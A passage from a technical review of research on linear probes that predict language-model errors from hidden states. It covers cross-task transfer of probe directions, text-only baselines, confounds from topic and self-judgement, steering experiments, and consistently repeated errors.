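A linear probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states. If models had one general signal of correctness, probes trained on different tasks should find similar directions. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, tested this on seven datasets. Three were factual questions without a passage or with trivia-style content (TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA), and the others were SQuAD, BioASQ, and two sets of mathematical word problems, SVAMP and GSM8K. They fitted logistic regressions to the hidden state at the end of the answer and compared the weights $\mathbf w_1$ and $\mathbf w_2$ of each pair of probes by cosine similarity:

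$$\cos(\mathbf w_1,\mathbf w_2)=\frac{\mathbf w_1\cdot\mathbf w_2}{\lVert\mathbf w_1\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf w_2\rVert}$$

For Qwen2.5-7B, most pairs of datasets had a similarity below 0.5. TriviaQA and NQ had a similarity above 0.7, and probes transferred well between them. When the researchers forced the probes to use few dimensions, the probes for TriviaQA and NQ shared more than 30% of their dimensions, while those for most pairs shared less than 15%.

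"Orthogonal" is too strong for these results. Orthogonal directions have a similarity of 0, and a similarity of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. Random directions in Qwen's 3,584 dimensions would almost always have a similarity between −0.05 and 0.05. A low similarity also doesn't prove that two probes use different information. In the earlier example with four labelled answers, the difference of means gave the direction (2, 0), and subtracting the second number from the first gave (1, −1). The similarity between these directions is only 0.71, even though they come from the same answers.

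Probes transferred better between datasets whose probe directions were more similar, with a correlation of 0.59. Similarity explains only 35% of the variation, though Azizian and colleagues write that the difference in direction causes the drop in performance. Their p-value of 0.000038 is also too small. It matches a test that treats all 42 ordered pairs of datasets as independent, but seven probes give only 21 different similarities.

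Their tests of combined training are more convincing because they measure performance directly. Probes trained on six datasets did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh. The researchers then took the directions learned separately from the six datasets and used labels from the seventh to find the best weighted sum. This still did worse than a new probe, so combining the six directions could not replace learning a new one. But one probe trained on all seven datasets did nearly as well as the task-specific probes. Someone who knows which tasks to expect can therefore train a single probe on labeled data from all of them.

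*Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (Cohen, Fahn and de Melo, 2025) reports similar results on 16 datasets, including programming and questions with lists of answers. The probes read the hidden state before the model answered. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions of probes trained on different datasets nearly all had similarities close to zero, and most probes performed close to chance on datasets they weren't trained on. The main exceptions were transfers among factual datasets and among three sets of mathematical word problems.

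These results need some caution because the paper reports accuracy rather than AUROC, and only for the best layer on each dataset. Choosing the best of 32 layers favours lucky results. On Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was 0.757 for TriviaQA but only 0.590 for Natural Questions and 0.577 for GSM8K. The "multiple types of uncertainty" in the title are only one possible explanation for why the probes found different directions on different datasets. The probes could instead have learned which topics or question formats the model tends to get wrong in each dataset, even if the kind of uncertainty is the same.

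### Predicting errors from the question alone

The most encouraging evidence for transfer comes from Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*. They trained difference-of-means probes on TriviaQA, using the hidden state at the end of the question, and tested them without retraining on five other datasets, which covered people's birth years, the countries that cities are in, simple sums, Olympic winners, and GSM8K's word problems.

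Each probe was compared with a classifier that had no access to the language model. It received only a numerical representation of each question's text, produced by an OpenAI embedding model, and labels showing which questions the language model answered correctly.

| AUROC on | Llama 3.1 8B, text only | Llama 3.1 8B, probe | Llama 3.3 70B, text only | Llama 3.3 70B, probe | Qwen 2.5 7B, text only | Qwen 2.5 7B, probe |
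| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 0.852 | 0.804 | 0.759 | 0.826 | 0.807 | 0.758 |
| Birth years | 0.630 | 0.722 | 0.583 | 0.708 | 0.723 | 0.800 |
| Cities | 0.663 | 0.732 | 0.672 | 0.880 | 0.708 | 0.842 |
| Sums | 0.528 | 0.858 | 0.449 | 0.835 | 0.400 | 0.837 |
| Olympics | 0.623 | 0.680 | 0.568 | 0.770 | 0.622 | 0.586 |
| GSM8K | 0.558 | 0.534 | 0.573 | 0.499 | 0.584 | 0.601 |

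On TriviaQA, the text classifier beat the probe for five of the six models, so much of what predicts an error on familiar questions can be read from the question alone. On the new factual questions and the sums, the probe usually did much better than the classifier, which suggests that the activations contain more general information about errors than the wording does.

The text classifier and the probe differ in method as well as input, since the classifier is a logistic regression and the probe is a difference of means. A logistic regression can fit TriviaQA more closely, which may explain both the text classifier's lead there and its larger losses on other tasks. Training both methods on both text and activations would separate the effect of the input from that of the method.

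The probe also beat the other methods less consistently than the paper claims. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues write that the probe was the strongest method on the Olympic questions, but the text classifier did better for Qwen. On simple sums, Llama 3.3 70B's verbalized confidence had an AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.835 for its probe. The baselines don't include the softmax probability of the answer.

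The probes trained on TriviaQA clearly failed on GSM8K, with AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.60 for all six models, and more TriviaQA labels didn't help. The probes did well on sums, so numbers alone aren't the problem. A possible reason is that at the end of a GSM8K question, the model hasn't yet written any of the steps where it may go wrong. But probes trained on GSM8K itself did reasonably well, so the hidden state does contain some information about these errors, in a direction that probes trained on trivia questions don't find.

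These results agree with those of Azizian and colleagues more than the two papers' titles suggest. Both teams found transfer between factual datasets, but little between factual datasets and word problems. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also found that the directions from their small datasets were mostly orthogonal, and that the direction from TriviaQA, which covers many topics, transferred best.

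### Doubt, difficulty or topic

A probe can predict errors without detecting any uncertainty in the model. Suppose a test has 100 trivia questions, of which a model gets 90 right, and 100 chemistry questions, of which it gets 50 right. A probe that detects only the topic and gives trivia questions higher scores has an AUROC of 0.74. On a test with only chemistry questions, its AUROC is 0.5. A probe that detects hard questions in general would still predict errors after that change of topic.

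Text-only classifiers are one way to test how much of a probe's success comes from topic and difficulty. Another is to compare a probe that sees only the question with one that reads the answer. Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026), in *Unsure but Certain*, did this with LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which fills in hidden tokens across the whole answer instead of writing from left to right. They put typing errors into GSM8K questions and tried to predict which answers were wrong. The model's own confidence had an AUROC of 0.575, the question probe 0.647 and the answer probe 0.720. About half of the answer probe's improvement over the model's confidence came from the question alone.

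Another probe in the same study detected typing errors in questions with an AUROC above 0.99, but its AUROC for predicting wrong answers was only 0.533. A hidden state can therefore contain clear information about a problem with the question that is almost useless for finding wrong answers. A signal about the question is the same for every possible answer, so it can't help choose between answers to one question. Yadav and colleagues conclude that it can't improve the ranking at all, but AUROC here compares answers to different questions, and their own question-only probe ranked these better than the model's confidence did.

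Another control is to use activations from a model that didn't write the text. These should work less well if a probe detects uncertainty specific to the model that wrote it. Srey and colleagues ran claims written by two larger models through Qwen3-4B and trained the same internal-variance probe on its activations. The AUROC was 0.687 on Qwen-3-8B's claims, compared with 0.681 using Qwen-3-8B's own activations, and 0.629 on Gemma-3-12B's claims, compared with 0.591 using Gemma's own. Internal variance therefore mostly seems to measure how plausible a claim is to language models in general, rather than uncertainty specific to the model that wrote it. Not every pair of models worked as well, and the AUROC on Qwen-3-8B's claims fell to 0.643 with Gemma's activations.

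This doesn't rule out a signal specific to each model. Kadavath and colleagues' classifiers, for example, predicted a model's own successes somewhat better than another model's.

A model's judgement of its own answer can also be confused with the answer's correctness, because the two usually agree. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) separates them by asking the model, in a separate turn after each answer, whether the answer is correct. It then sorts the answers into four groups, by whether they are correct and whether the model judged them correct.

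| | Model says its answer is correct | Model says its answer is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer is right | Agreement | Conflict |
| Answer is wrong | Conflict | Agreement |

If the model's opinion of whether its answers are correct is right for 90% of them, a probe that detects only this opinion can be 90% accurate. It would be wrong on every answer in the two conflict groups, where that opinion is wrong, but a probe that detects correctness itself should still work there. The conflict groups contained 249 to 2,146 answers, depending on the model and subject, which is enough to test this.

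Cohen and colleagues offer weaker evidence on the same question. They asked each model whether it knew the answers and found correlations of 0.38 to 0.45 between the accuracy of the models' replies and the accuracy of the probes. If these correlations were calculated from averages for each of 16 datasets, as they appear to be, even 0.45 could be due to chance. Such a correlation also wouldn't show that the replies and the probes agree on individual questions.

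### Pushing a hidden state along the probe's direction

All of these controls look for correlations. Steering changes the hidden state and observes what the model does. Yadav and colleagues took the probe's weights $\mathbf u$ and added a multiple $\alpha$ of the following vector to the hidden state of every answer token in LLaDA-8B:

$$\mathbf d=\frac{\mathbf u}{\lVert\mathbf u\rVert^2}$$

Since $\mathbf u\cdot\mathbf d=1$, this changes the probe's logit by exactly $\alpha$. The experiment used values of $\alpha$ from −4 to 4 on 200 GSM8K questions with typing errors, and compared the effect with that of random vectors of the same length.

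Pushing along the probe's direction towards "correct" made the model's answer slightly less probable. If the direction represented the model's confidence in its answer, the answer should have become more probable. The log probability fell by 0.0016 for each unit of $\alpha$, so going from −4 to 4 lowered the probability by about 1.3% of its value. The fall was about the same for right and wrong answers. Random vectors had a smaller effect in the opposite direction, so the effect, though tiny, is specific to the probe's direction.

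In a separate test, the researchers applied the same push while the model generated answers to 100 questions, and accuracy didn't change measurably. They say the direction causally affects the model's confidence but not its correctness. The claim about confidence is somewhat overstated, because the effect was small and had an unexpected sign. The experiment also covers only one diffusion model, one dataset and one kind of typing error, so it provides little evidence about ordinary language models.

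The probe was fitted once on GSM8K and still worked with other kinds of typing errors, such as wrong keys and extra letters. But it needed new labels for each new task, and even with them it helped on only five of eleven benchmarks. On WinoGrande it lowered the AUROC by 0.07.

### Errors a model makes every time

When a model gives the same wrong answer every time, sampling can't reveal the error, and the softmax probability is usually high. A probe could in principle still recognise the error, but Orgad and colleagues' probes were much worse at identifying consistent wrong answers than ones that varied between samples.

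The detectors that Tan, Sun and colleagues evaluated in *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) did poorly on these errors. The researchers suspect that information from the model that gave the answer isn't enough to detect them. If the model has learned something false, its hidden states may look much the same as when it has learned something true.

Different models tend to make different consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read the first model's answer and trained another probe on the second model's hidden states. This significantly improved detection of consistent errors, both on the dataset used for training and on others.

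The second probe's advantage may come more from the second model's knowledge than from probing. A simple test would be to ask the second model the same question and check whether it agrees with the first, or to use the softmax probability it gives to the first model's answer. Neither method needs correctness labels. All of these checks are likely to fail when both models have learned the same false answer.
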